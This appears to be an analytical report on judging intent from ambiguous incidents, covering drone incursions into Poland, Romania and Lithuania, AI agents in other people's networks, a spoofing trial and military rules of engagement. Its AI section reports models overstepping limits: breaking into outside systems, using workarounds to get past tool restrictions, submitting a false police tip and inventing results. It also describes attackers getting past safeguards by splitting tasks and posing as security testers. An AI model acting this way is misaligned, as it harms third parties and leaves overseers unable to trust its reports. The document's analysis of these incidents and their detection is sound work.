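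The count makes 19 unrelated accidents very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a single accident that affected many drones. If each of 420 drones had a 1% chance of straying into Poland, independently of the others, the chance of 19 or more doing so would be about one in 12 million. But a single jammer, or one wrong setting in a batch of route files, can misdirect many drones together. If that happened on one attack night in 200, the chance of a night like this would be about the same.

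### The public readings

After Russian drones entered Poland, Trump first posted "Here we go!" and later suggested that it could have been an accident. Tusk wrote that Poland would also have preferred a mistake, "But it wasn't. And we know it." A deputy defense minister called the incursion a deliberate attack, and Germany's defense minister agreed that Russia had sent the drones on purpose. NATO began a threat assessment and reinforced its eastern flank, which it could do without first deciding what Russia had intended.

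Russia's defense ministry offered to consult Poland, while its chargé d'affaires in Warsaw said nobody had shown that the drones were Russian. The chief of the Belarusian general staff said that electronic warfare had pushed the drones into Belarus, and that Belarus had tracked them and warned Poland. Russian state media promoted the theory that Ukraine had launched them to draw Poland into the war. Russia had a motive to deny responsibility whether or not it had sent the drones, so its denials are weak evidence. Its statement about targets could be true even if the incursion was deliberate, because a flight that tests air defenses doesn't need a target.

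PISM gives some evidence of preparation. Before the incursion, accounts known for spreading Russian disinformation claimed that Ukraine was planning a provocation on the Belarusian border. This evidence is weaker if such accounts make similar claims in most months. But PISM also found that Russia had not activated the networks behind Overload and Doppelgänger, two of its main campaigns against Poland, although it would presumably have had time to do so before a planned operation.

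### Three explanations compared

Somebody may have sent the drones to Poland deliberately. The drones may also have strayed from routes into Ukraine even though the planners took ordinary care to keep them out of Poland. Or the planners may have chosen routes and equipment that made crossings likely, not caring where the drones came down. A stray drone leaves the same wreckage whether its planners were careful or indifferent, so physical evidence can hardly distinguish the two.

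The ratios in the table are rough judgments. A ratio of 4 : 1 : 3 means that the evidence is four times as probable if somebody sent the drones deliberately as it is if they strayed despite ordinary care, and three times as probable if the planners were indifferent.

| Evidence | Deliberate : stray : indifferent | Reason | Partisan source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 crossings in one night | 4 : 1 : 3 | Accidental crossings on this scale need a shared cause | Polish officials made the counts, but residents photographed several wrecks |
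| One drone 250 km inside Poland | 2 : 1 : 1 | A planned route explains it easily, and overshooting could too | Polish media, with a recovered wreck |
| A huge attack on Ukraine the same night | 1 : 2 : 2 | Strays need an attack, while a deliberate sender could pick another night but would lose the cover | Polish figures, for an attack that nobody disputes |
| Easily jammed drones that had strayed before, even into allied Belarus | 1 : 2 : 2 | Real strays must involve drones that can stray | No |
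| Extra fuel tanks on similar drones elsewhere | 3 : 2 : 2 | Long range helps a flight into Poland, but also one to western Ukraine | **Yes**, a Polish analyst speaking to the state news agency |
| Explosives in several drones | 1 : 1 : 1 | Ordinary attacks on Ukraine mix armed drones and decoys | **Yes**, a Polish general |
| Posts blaming Ukraine before and during the night | 2 : 1 : 1 | They could reflect foreknowledge or habit | **Yes**, PISM |
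| Russia's statement that it had no targets in Poland | 1 : 1 : 1 | Russia would say this in any case | **Yes**, Russia |
| Belarus's account of jamming and a warning | 1 : 1 : 1 | It would suit Belarus in any case | **Yes**, Russia's ally |

Multiplying the first four rows gives 2 : 1 : 3, which slightly favors indifference. Adding the fuel tanks and the posts gives 6 : 1 : 3, which favors deliberate sending. Both items come from Polish sources, and Poland is a party to the dispute. The calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the rows as independent when a single navigation fault could explain both the number of drones and how far one of them flew.

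The conclusion also depends on base rates. An observer who initially thought ordinary strays ten times as common as deliberate incursions would still consider a stray more likely after taking every row into account. The evidence makes an innocent accident less likely, but it can't settle whether Russia deliberately sent the drones across the border or didn't care where they went.

### An apartment block in Galați

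In the most destructive of the incidents, on 29 May 2026, a drone carrying a 50-kilogram explosive payload hit an apartment building in Galați, a Romanian city close to the Ukrainian border, starting a fire and injuring two people. *Drones Over Europe*, an analysis by legal scholars in Just Security, reports that President Nicușor Dan identified the drone as a Russian Geran-2 and suggested that Ukrainian air defenses had probably hit it and changed its course. This was one of the most innocent explanations given for any of the incidents.

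Identifying the drone and how it could have gone off course made an accident plausible. Gerans resist jamming better than Gerberas, but a good antenna can't keep a drone on course after it loses part of a wing. Russia was also attacking Ukraine near the border, so Romania didn't need to assume that anyone had meant to hit Galați. Romania's military described the event as an effect of the conflict at its border, not an attack on the country. It also wanted to reassure the public, which gave it a reason to prefer this explanation regardless of the evidence.

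Russia did not adopt the explanation. President Vladimir Putin refused to take responsibility, accused Romania of jumping to conclusions and suggested that the drone might have been Ukrainian. NATO's secretary-general called Russia's behavior reckless. That charge is close to the interpretation that Russia was indifferent, and it would hold even if nobody had aimed at the building.

### The armed drone over Lithuania

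Around midnight on 15 September 2026, the Lithuanian military detected a drone that had apparently come from Belarus. Italian jets shot it down at about 12:20 a.m. It was the first drone shot down over Lithuania. Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian military withholds conclusions after drone shot down* (2026) reports that the military promised to investigate and refused to rush to conclusions.

BNS's *Ministras* (2026) reports that the drone carried an explosive, which specialists made safe, and that the jets brought it down near the Kruonis hydroelectric plant. These early facts looked alarming, but a drone that flies 100 kilometres across any country will often pass near something important, and the jets also influenced where this one fell.

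The next day President Gitanas Nausėda said the drone was a Gerbera that had probably been heading for Ukraine when Ukrainian electronic warfare knocked it off course, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026). He had offered no public conclusion about a day and a half earlier, but the drone's identification and preliminary intelligence led him to explain the incident as an accident. The same day his defense minister urged people to wait for the investigation, according to Lrytas' *Kaunas is the ongoing investigation into the downed drone* (2026).

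The minister had good reason to wait, because the military was still examining the drone's electronics to learn more about its target, according to NTB's *Nedskutt drone i Litauen var trolig russisk, ifølge presidenten*. A stored route ending in Ukraine would be strong evidence that the drone had strayed, while one ending in Lithuania would nearly prove that it was sent there on purpose. Radar tracks and explosives are less reliable for telling the two apart.

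Explosives on board are particularly poor evidence of a deliberate attack in the Baltic states, because armed Ukrainian drones stray there too. nra.lv's *Lietuva plašāk komentē svētdienas drona incidentu* (2026) describes one that entered Lithuania from Poland in October 2026 and exploded. Governments in the region generally blame Russian jamming for such flights. After a NATO jet shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia in May, Ukraine apologized for the "unintended incident", according to The Journal's *Residents of Lithuania's capital told to shelter*. If Russia deliberately diverted a Ukrainian drone toward Latvia, the hostile intent would be Russia's, even though the wreck would carry Ukrainian markings.

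### The drone that turned east

On 23 November 2026, a Russian drone briefly crossed into Poland during another wave of strikes on Ukraine. Polish commanders authorized their forces to shoot it down. According to Reuters' *Poland blames Russia for drone incursion* (2026), they held fire after it turned east, citing the danger to civilians. A deputy defense minister said it was a surveillance drone over a densely populated area, where falling debris could have caused serious damage.

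Even so, another deputy defense minister, Paweł Zalewski, said Poland assumed the crossing was deliberate because it was "hard to imagine this being a coincidence", Reuters reports. The decision not to shoot the drone down therefore didn't depend on a belief that it had strayed.

The turn is good evidence that the drone could still steer, which makes a dead engine or a complete loss of control unlikely. It's much weaker evidence about why the drone crossed. An operator would turn a drone around after taking pictures, but also after noticing that it had crossed by mistake. A preprogrammed drone may also stray slightly over the border during a planned turn because of a small navigation error. Outsiders did not know whether a pilot or a program had made this turn.

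The main difference from September 2025 was that objects had landed at three places in southeastern Poland three days before the new crossing. The Xinhua reporter 王 (2026) writes in *波兰称俄一架无人机短暂侵犯其领空* that the defense minister first described them as two possible missiles and one possible jet-powered drone. By the time of the new crossing, Poland was describing all three as Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles.

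Zalewski's inference from coincidence is weaker than it sounds, because both incidents happened during large attacks on Ukraine. If Russia launched such attacks on 50 nights a year and something accidentally entered Poland on one attack night in ten, accidents would occur on two consecutive attack nights about once every two years. Anyone who watches the border for several years should therefore expect to see such a pair.

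Poland had previously made crossing the border the condition for opening fire. Großwald's *Poland's Operational Commander Issues a Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for a Jet Drone* (2026) reports that on 17 September the commander cleared F-16 pilots in advance to fire on a fast object if it crossed. The object came down four kilometres short of the border, near the Ukrainian town of Yahodyn. Attacks that close to the border will send some drones across by accident, even if every pilot and planner intends to keep them on the Ukrainian side.

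### Why accidents are useful to a hostile sender

On the same day, Tusk told parliament that Russia was planning drone or missile strikes on countries that support Ukraine and would pass them off as accidents. According to NPR's *Poland's prime minister warns of Russian 'accidental' attacks on Ukraine's allies* (2026), he said Russia aimed to weaken NATO's willingness to respond together and to show that Article 5, the alliance's promise of collective defense, "exists only in theory". He cited intelligence from NATO, Ukrainian and American agencies but didn't say which information came from whom, and outsiders can't check his claim. He saw no sign of an invasion. Russia's foreign ministry called the week's accusations "contrived" and "far-fetched".

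The method he described would work because real accidents are common. Suppose an observer initially puts the odds that a deliberate incursion has been ordered for tonight at 1 to 199, and that such an order would certainly produce a crossing. If drones stray across the border by accident one night in 100, a crossing multiplies those odds by 100 and raises the probability of an order to about 33%. If they stray one night in four, a crossing multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the probability to about 2%. The deliberate flight is the same in both cases, but it is much weaker evidence of an order when malfunctions are frequent.

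A sender doesn't have to arrange these malfunctions. If it flies cheap drones with poor antennas near a border, the other side's jammers and air defenses will cause accidents that the sender can blame on them. Each accident makes the next crossing easier to excuse. Just Security cites a count in which the Galați incident was at least the 28th Russian drone incursion into Romania since 2022. Earlier accidents also protect an honest sender, because observers are less likely to treat its next stray drone as an attack.

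Hiding among accidental strays also restricts what a hostile sender can do. To pass for an accident, a deliberate incursion has to happen on a night of attacks, with an ordinary drone, somewhere a stray could plausibly reach. Three drones that hit the same radar station within a minute would look like an attack even in a year with a hundred strays. A single drone that hits an apartment building would not, as in Galați, so a hostile sender could still do a lot of harm.

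If Tusk's warning is true, the appearance of an accident is almost worthless as evidence, because an observer would expect to find wreckage from a jammed decoy after either a real accident or a well-disguised attack. But the warning could also lead people to treat every accident as deliberate. It may have been useful whether or not the intelligence was good, because allies who were told to expect the excuse of an accident may be less likely to accept it.

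### What repeated incidents can show

The locations of many crossings can be much stronger evidence of intent than a single crossing near a military site. Suppose that a quarter of accidental strays pass within 10 kilometres of a military site, because a quarter of the country lies that close to one, and that half of deliberate flights do. A single crossing within that distance then favors a deliberate campaign over an accident by 2 to 1. If 10 of 20 separate crossings pass that close, the evidence favors a campaign by about 18 to 1. If only 5 of 20 do, it favors accidents by about 14 to 1.

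This inference works only if the crossings are independent. The drones that entered Poland in September 2025 may have used the same route file or been diverted by the same jammer, in which case they count as closer to one incident than to 20.

The timing and direction of crossings can also help observers tell accidents from deliberate incursions. Accidental strays should become more common when Russia launches more drones or when jamming increases, and they should go in every direction that the jamming and the routes allow. Strays into Belarus are a useful comparison because Russia has no evident reason to send decoys into its ally's airspace deliberately. If crossings into Poland doubled while crossings into Belarus stayed level, heavier regionwide jamming would be a poor explanation. The comparison may be unreliable, however, because Belarus has little reason to publish a complete count.

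A drone's location can also suggest that it did not stray. In the week of Tusk's speech, the Polish military recovered a Russian drone with a warhead off Poland's northwestern coast, far from any obvious route to Ukraine. This drone is harder to explain as a stray than the one over Lithuania, although a wreck can float a long way from where it fell.

Repeated incursions help observers distinguish indifference from ordinary accident more than they help reveal deliberate attacks. A government whose drone strays once may not have known that this could happen. After 28 incursions into Romania, Russian planners know that attacks near the Danube send drones across the border. If they keep using the same routes, they have accepted that risk, even if every drone was aimed at Ukraine. Observers can check whether anything changes after each incident, such as whether routes move farther from the border.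 If nothing changes, that is some evidence of indifference, but a planner who cares about the neighbor and cares more about the target would also keep the same routes.

Jamming can make all of these comparisons unreliable. In the air base example, suppose someone installs jammers around the bases, so that drones lose their way there and half of the accidental strays also pass nearby. The likelihood ratio for each crossing falls to 1, so even 200 crossings don't help distinguish deliberate flights from accidents. An analyst who doesn't know about the jammers will keep multiplying by 2 and become more certain with every accident that the crossings are deliberate. Militaries move their jammers and keep their positions secret, so the analyst may never learn about them.

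The record is also unreliable. On the Sunday before the shootdown in Lithuania, the authorities warned residents about a radar trace that turned out to be a flock of birds, BNS reports. The same day, they had too little data to issue a warning about the object near Varėna. New radars will detect more crossings even if the number of drones stays the same. The origin of some drones never becomes public, and if governments investigate alarming cases more thoroughly than less alarming ones, the solved cases do not represent the rest.

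A sender can also change its tactics once it knows what analysts are counting. If they count flights near bases, it can send its deliberate flights over farmland and direct one toward a base only when it needs to. It may change its drones for unrelated reasons. A decoy with a better antenna, or one that steers by comparing camera images with a map, would stray less often under jamming. A crossing by such a drone would be stronger evidence of intent than a crossing by a Gerbera, and analysts who judged it by the Gerberas' long record of accidents would be too quick to call it accidental.

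## Software agents in other people's networks and markets

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools, accounts or websites. Unlike a downed drone, it leaves investigators no hardware to take apart, only records on the computers it contacted. When an unknown agent reaches a firm's website, the firm's logs record the time of each request, the network address it came from, the page or service requested, and any account used. If the agent gets inside the network, other logs may record its commands, the files it opened and how much data it sent out. The network address often belongs to a company that rents computers to anyone, so it may not identify the sender. A request can also include the name of the program that sent it, but a sender can enter any name, so the firm can't rely on it without a cryptographic signature.

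### Four purposes with the same first steps

Suppose an agent lists the software running on a hospital's public web services, identifies the versions, finds one with a known flaw, and uses the flaw to read a password file. A spy might do this to reach patient records, a saboteur to reach the controls of medical equipment, and a security researcher to warn the hospital. An over-eager assistant might do it because its user asked for a document that turned out to be behind a login.

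*Learning About the Adversary* (Nadeem, Verwer and Yang, 2023) describes a model by the defense company Lockheed Martin that divides an intrusion into seven steps, from scanning for information to "actions on objectives". The intruder's purpose mostly affects the last step, when the spy copies files, the saboteur deletes them and the researcher writes to the hospital, so a defender who waits for that step learns the purpose when the harm is already happening.

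In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan examined how states interpret intrusions into their networks. A state that wants to be able to attack a rival's network in a crisis has to break in long beforehand, because gaining access takes time. A state that only fears attack also has reason to break in, to find out what its rival is planning. A rival that discovers an intruder can't tell which kind it is, and may respond with intrusions of its own. Even an intruder who came only to spy can later use the same access to do damage, so a correct judgment of its intent may not stay correct.

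Buchanan wrote about operations that governments had ordered. With an AI agent, a defender must also consider whether anyone ordered the intrusion. Base rates still help, since most intruders steal or spy and few destroy anything. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. If so, past intruders' goals remain a useful guide, except for agents acting without orders, which hardly appear in the record.

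### Alerts, decoys and tests for automation

Most activity in network logs is harmless, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a firm records a million events a day, 100 of which belong to an intrusion, and its detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. The detector would raise about 10,000 alerts a day, and fewer than 1% of them would be real.

An alert is much more likely to be real if a second source supports it. Nadeem and colleagues give the example of an alert for data theft, which an analyst should check against the computer's own logs to see whether anyone opened a sensitive file and sent it out. Suppose there are 90 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, and 80% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones pass this check. That leaves 72 real alerts and about 100 false ones, so the probability that an alert is real rises from about 1% to 42%. The gain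 is smaller if one harmless cause, such as a nightly backup, can both trigger the alert and produce matching log entries.

Laboratory error rates are a poor guide to what a firm should expect. In one widely used set of test data, which researchers made by running infected virtual machines, the network address and port number almost always identify the infected machines. A detector can score nearly perfectly by learning those two details, which would not help it in a real network. Attackers also adapt. Nadeem and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fooled several malware detectors by altering less than 1% of the malware's code. Ordinary changes cause errors too, because a detector that has learned what is normal may treat a software update as an attack.

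A honeypot is a decoy system set up only to attract intruders. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so a visit is much stronger evidence of an intrusion than an alert on a busy server. Observers can learn little about an intruder's purpose from one decoy, but they can learn more from several different ones. Suppose a hospital sets up a false patient database and a false control panel for ventilators. If 60% of saboteurs would open the panel and only 10% of spies would, a visit to the panel favors sabotage over spying by 6 to 1. An agent that tries every system it finds will open both decoys, whatever its sender wanted. A careful intruder may recognize the decoys, and Nadeem and colleagues call the design of realistic ones an open area of research.

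Detecting automated behavior is different from inferring intent. No person can send several requests a second for hours, so speed is excellent evidence that a program is at work, but it is poor evidence of hostility because search engines and price comparison services are fast too. Regular timing also helps expose simple malicious programs, which are more predictable than people, but an agent that reads each reply before choosing its next step may not act at regular intervals.

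### An espionage campaign seen from the provider's side

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to break into other organizations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but does not publish its evidence for this.

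Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing a program to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and chose which data to take.

Observers could not have inferred the attackers' purpose from the tools, which were mostly the free ones that professional security testers use. The attackers also split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate alone, and told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Claude therefore had less information about the operation than the targets or Anthropic did.

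| Evidence | What a target could see | What Anthropic could see |
|---|---|---|
| Scans and break-ins | Those on its own network, if its logs caught them | Those against all the targets, often in parallel |
| Stated purpose | None | A claim to be doing defensive tests |
| Human decisions | Pauses, at most | Approvals before each escalation |
| Stolen data | That data had left | That Claude was sorting it by intelligence value |
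| Sender | Network addresses | The accounts behind the requests |

The sorting of stolen data is the best evidence of espionage in the table. A security tester needs only a few sample records to show that theft is possible, and has no use for a ranking of the client's secrets. In one example, Claude also created a hidden account to get back in later. The target could have found that account, but it would not have distinguished espionage from sabotage, because a saboteur would want one too.

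A target could have exposed the cover story more easily than Anthropic could. Professional testers have a contract with the organization they test, so a target only needed to ask its own staff whether anyone had hired testers. This check shows whether an intrusion was agreed, much as prior notice does for satellites, but not whether an uninvited intruder is a spy, an unpaid researcher or an agent that has gone astray.

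The provider's records can also be inaccurate or incomplete. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. A transcript that describes a successful theft is therefore weak evidence of one until somebody checks the target's logs. Anthropic could see only the use of its own models, so it would have missed anything the attackers did without them.

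### When no provider is watching

By late 2026, many attackers no longer needed an AI provider that could monitor them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre had seen a rise in these attacks since September. The attackers were using software "originally designed for red teaming", meaning authorized practice attacks, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The centre found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave the agents no abilities that a typical attacker would lack.

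Victims mainly saw the speed and breadth of the attacks. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the centre describing automated attempts across an organization's internet-facing services "in quick succession". Some attacks caused downtime, while others gave the attackers a foothold that agents or people could use later.

An authorized practice attack with the same software would produce much the same log entries. The centre could call these incidents hostile because organizations reported them as attacks after their systems had gone down or the attackers had gained access. A firm in the first minute of a scan doesn't yet know whether either will happen. It also can't count on a warning like the ones Anthropic sent in 2025, because attackers may run an open model on their own computers, where no company holds the prompts. If they buy resold access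 instead, the provider has the prompts, but the account may identify only the reseller.

### A false tip to the police

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. The tip said its writer had possibly seen a person matching the description near the scene. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

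The only clue in the tip's text was that it mentioned someone matching a description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic noted that the website gave no description to match. If one tip in ten is invented, and half of invented tips but only 5% of honest ones refer to details that aren't on the page, this clue raises the probability that the tip was invented from 10% to 53%. A detective would have had reason to doubt the tip but couldn't have been certain it was invented, because an honest witness could have read a description in a newspaper.

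The police could not have told from the wording whether a machine or a human hoaxer wrote the tip. Their website's logs might have helped if they showed that it came from a data center, since few witnesses would send a tip from one. Even then, the police could not have worked out why it was sent. They might reasonably have suspected a prank, an attempt to mislead the investigation, or a test of their website.

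Only Anthropic could explain that it had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. By this account, the message was deceptive, but nobody intended to deceive the police. Anthropic wanted a test, and the model completed a task that fitted the page.

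Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the explanation in its own test logs but did not find the tip there until 28 September, 72 days after the submission. The police heard nine days later and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The spam filter had kept the tip from detectives, the only people who might have asked about it sooner.

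Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such incidents into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around a browsing tool's limits. Some involved American government websites, and Anthropic notified each agency. Fortune quotes Anthropic's explanation that most were cases of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. In an agency's logs, such a workaround would look like the start of an intrusion, since both show a visitor getting past a barrier.

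### Break-ins that the sender did not intend

More serious cases came from tests in which the model was supposed to attack a target. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet.

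The machine's task was to attack, so its commands would have looked like an attack. A victim who concluded that the intruder was deliberately breaking in would have been right about the machine's objective but wrong about the sender's. Few victims drew any conclusion, however. According to the headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), two of the three companies in the first disclosure had not noticed the intrusions.

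Anthropic had trouble finding the cases too. It found three incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other incidents as severe. Because Claude was reviewing transcripts of Claude, it may have shared some blind spots with the models it was judging.

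The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. A victim who correctly traced the activity to a British government body might have wrongly concluded that it was a state operation.

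The spies of 2025 told Claude they were only testing, so a recipient has little reason to believe a stranger who says the same. Full transcripts are more convincing because they show the instructions and each step that followed. But the company that sent the agent usually holds them, and it has an interest in a mild interpretation. For instance, Anthropic called the impact of the October cases minimal, and recipients can check that only for their own systems. Outside review reduces this problem. Anthropic found the missed transcripts while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation group.

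### A court reads a trading program

In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Judge Ripple, 2017), a US federal appeals court examined in detail what the owner of a trading program intended, and upheld his conviction for fraud and spoofing. In trading law, spoofing means placing an order to buy or sell with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it.

Coscia's programs followed fixed rules at high speed. In one round of copper trading, he wanted to sell five contracts at 32,755 (in the exchange's units), above the market price. His program placed large orders to buy at 32,740, then 32,745, then 32,750. The apparent demand pushed the price up, and his five contracts sold. The program then did the reverse. It bid 32,750 for five contracts and offered 184 contracts for sale at falling prices until somebody sold to him, then cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over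 roughly ten weeks in 2011, the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned him $1.4 million.

Cancelling orders is normal, and Coscia's lawyers pointed out that high-speed traders cancel 98% of theirs. The prosecution therefore had to show that his cancellations were different, so it compared his large orders with his own small ones and with other people's trading.

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
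|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-speed traders |
| Average order as a share of average trade | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

A single cancelled order would have shown almost nothing about Coscia's intent. About 99% of his large orders were gone within a second, compared with 35% of other high-speed traders' large orders, so one quick disappearance gives a likelihood ratio of only about 2.8. The comparison with his own small orders is stronger evidence. He placed both kinds in the same markets during the same weeks, so market conditions can't easily explain why the small orders were hundreds of times more likely to be filled in Chicago.

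The 450,000 orders all came from the same few rules, so they were not independent pieces of evidence. They proved that the pattern was no accident, but not why the rules existed. The offense also requires that the trader intend to cancel the order when placing it. Placing a real order and withdrawing it when conditions change is legal, and Coscia argued that his orders were real and that anyone could have traded on them.

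The rules and the instructions behind them were direct evidence on that question, because they existed before any of the orders. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, once the small order was complete, or as soon as part of a large order was filled. The last rule is the hardest to give an innocent explanation for, since a trader who wants to buy fifty contracts should be glad to get the first ten. Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were "used to pump" the market. When investigators asked why only the large orders had such rules, Coscia answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that the rules reduced his risk.

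The court relied on the trades, the rules and the testimony together, and did not hold that code alone proves intent. It wrote that no single piece of evidence necessarily establishes spoofing. Because it was reviewing a jury's verdict, it asked only whether a rational jury could have reached that verdict, viewing the evidence in the prosecution's favor. Ripple thought a jury "easily could have" found intent on that evidence.

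### When no line of code states the aim

Suppose a firm trains a trading model by rewarding it for profit, and the model learns to place large orders and withdraw them. No line of its code corresponds to Coscia's cancellation rules, because the behavior is spread across millions of numbers set by training. There is also no programmer who can testify that the client asked for a decoy.

An investigator with a copy of the model could still learn much more than from the trades alone. In a simulated market, the investigator could have another trader try to accept one of the model's large orders a thousand times, and check whether the model always cancels the order just beforehand. The investigator could also remove the small orders. If the model then stops placing large orders, it was placing them to help the small ones. Experiments like these, or like putting an obstacle in a drone's path, can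 distinguish between explanations that fit the same past behavior.

These tests would show what the model is disposed to do, which is close to an intent to cancel, but not what any person intended. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behavior alone can't separate a system's goals from its competence matters less here, because the investigator doesn't need to know what the model ultimately values. The harder problem is connecting the model's behavior to the firm. The best substitute for Park would be the engineer who chose the reward, along with the records of any tests run before the model was put to use. If those records show that managers saw the pattern and kept the model running, the managers resemble the planners who keep sending drones along a route they know leads to strays. The records would then be good evidence of indifference, but a prosecutor under the spoofing law would have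 to prove an intent to cancel.

Agents built on language models are easier to investigate in one respect, because their instructions are written in ordinary words. Had Coscia used one, his request for a decoy would have appeared in the prompt. But the instructions in the Philadelphia case mentioned neither witnesses nor murders, and the model still invented a sighting. A sender who wants a harmful result can therefore give a broad, respectable instruction, such as "make as much money as you can within the rules", and keep whichever agent happens to cheat. The prompt would then make the sender look innocent, and investigators would have to look for evidence of intent in the record of which agents the sender tried and discarded.

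## From a reading of intent to a response

The court in Coscia's case had plenty of time to study trades that were years old, but an officer watching an unidentified drone approach a ship may have five minutes to decide whether to act or wait.

### The test of hostile intent

American forces abroad follow the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005). *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still treats this document as the main reference. Much of the 2005 document is secret, but *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for military lawyers, gives the central definitions. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against the United States, its forces, or other people and property they have orders to protect. Either one gives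 a commander the right and the obligation to defend the unit.

To judge hostile intent in this sense, the officer has to decide whether an attack is coming, not what the sender wants. A drone whose software has mistaken the ship for a target poses the same threat as one sent to sink it, so the officer can leave the sender's policy for others to work out.

"Imminent" doesn't necessarily mean immediate. Somebody at any level of command may judge whether a threat is imminent, considering all the facts and circumstances known to American forces at the time. If time permits, the unit should try to calm the situation, but the rules don't require this. Its response may be more violent than the threat, but it may not go beyond what is needed to respond decisively. Once Washington has declared a force hostile, units may fire on it without waiting for threatening behavior, and they only need to identify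 the target as part of that force.

These definitions include no probability. An officer who wanted one could compare the costs of the two possible errors, and fire when the probability of an attack exceeds this threshold:

threshold = cost of a mistaken shot / (cost of a mistaken shot + cost of a missed attack)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If mistakenly shooting down an empty drone over open water is a ninety-ninth as bad as letting an attack through, the threshold is 1%. The drone in the earlier border example had a 17% chance of being an attacker, which would justify shooting at an empty machine but not at an aircraft that might be full of passengers. The calculation leaves out possible retaliation by the drone's owner, which would make a mistaken shot worse.

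For bases on American soil, the Pentagon has made part of this judgment in advance. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond 'fence line'* (2026) reports that under new guidance, unauthorized surveillance of a designated facility "explicitly constitutes a threat". Commanders may now also act beyond the base's perimeter. Like RAND's proposal to judge satellites by their behavior, the guidance spares a commander from working out why somebody is filming. It will also class some curious hobbyists as threats. The military counted about 420 drone incursions over its installations in the year to September 2025, up from 230 the year before, and nobody has shown that most of them were hostile.

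### Seven minutes on the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The case shows how people can keep a wrong expectation despite correct instrument readings. It is not a case about autonomy, since the airliner had a crew and naval officers decided to fire.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's recordings.

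| Time (GMT) | What the crew reported or did | What the recordings show |
|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | Radar detects an aircraft 87 km away | Flight 655 has just taken off |
| 6:50 | Crew members report an F-14 after a momentary military transponder signal | The aircraft is sending a civilian code |
| 6:51 | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away | The aircraft is 52 km away and climbing |
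| 6:52 | The captain holds fire at 37 km, partly because the aircraft is emitting no radar signals | It climbs through 10,000 feet |
| 6:53–6:54 | A crew member reports that it is descending, and the captain fires | It is still climbing, and the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet |

The military signal probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an operator wrongly matched it to the plane taking off. A sailor then checked the airline schedule but overlooked Flight 655, partly because the room was dark, the time zones were confusing and the flight was late.

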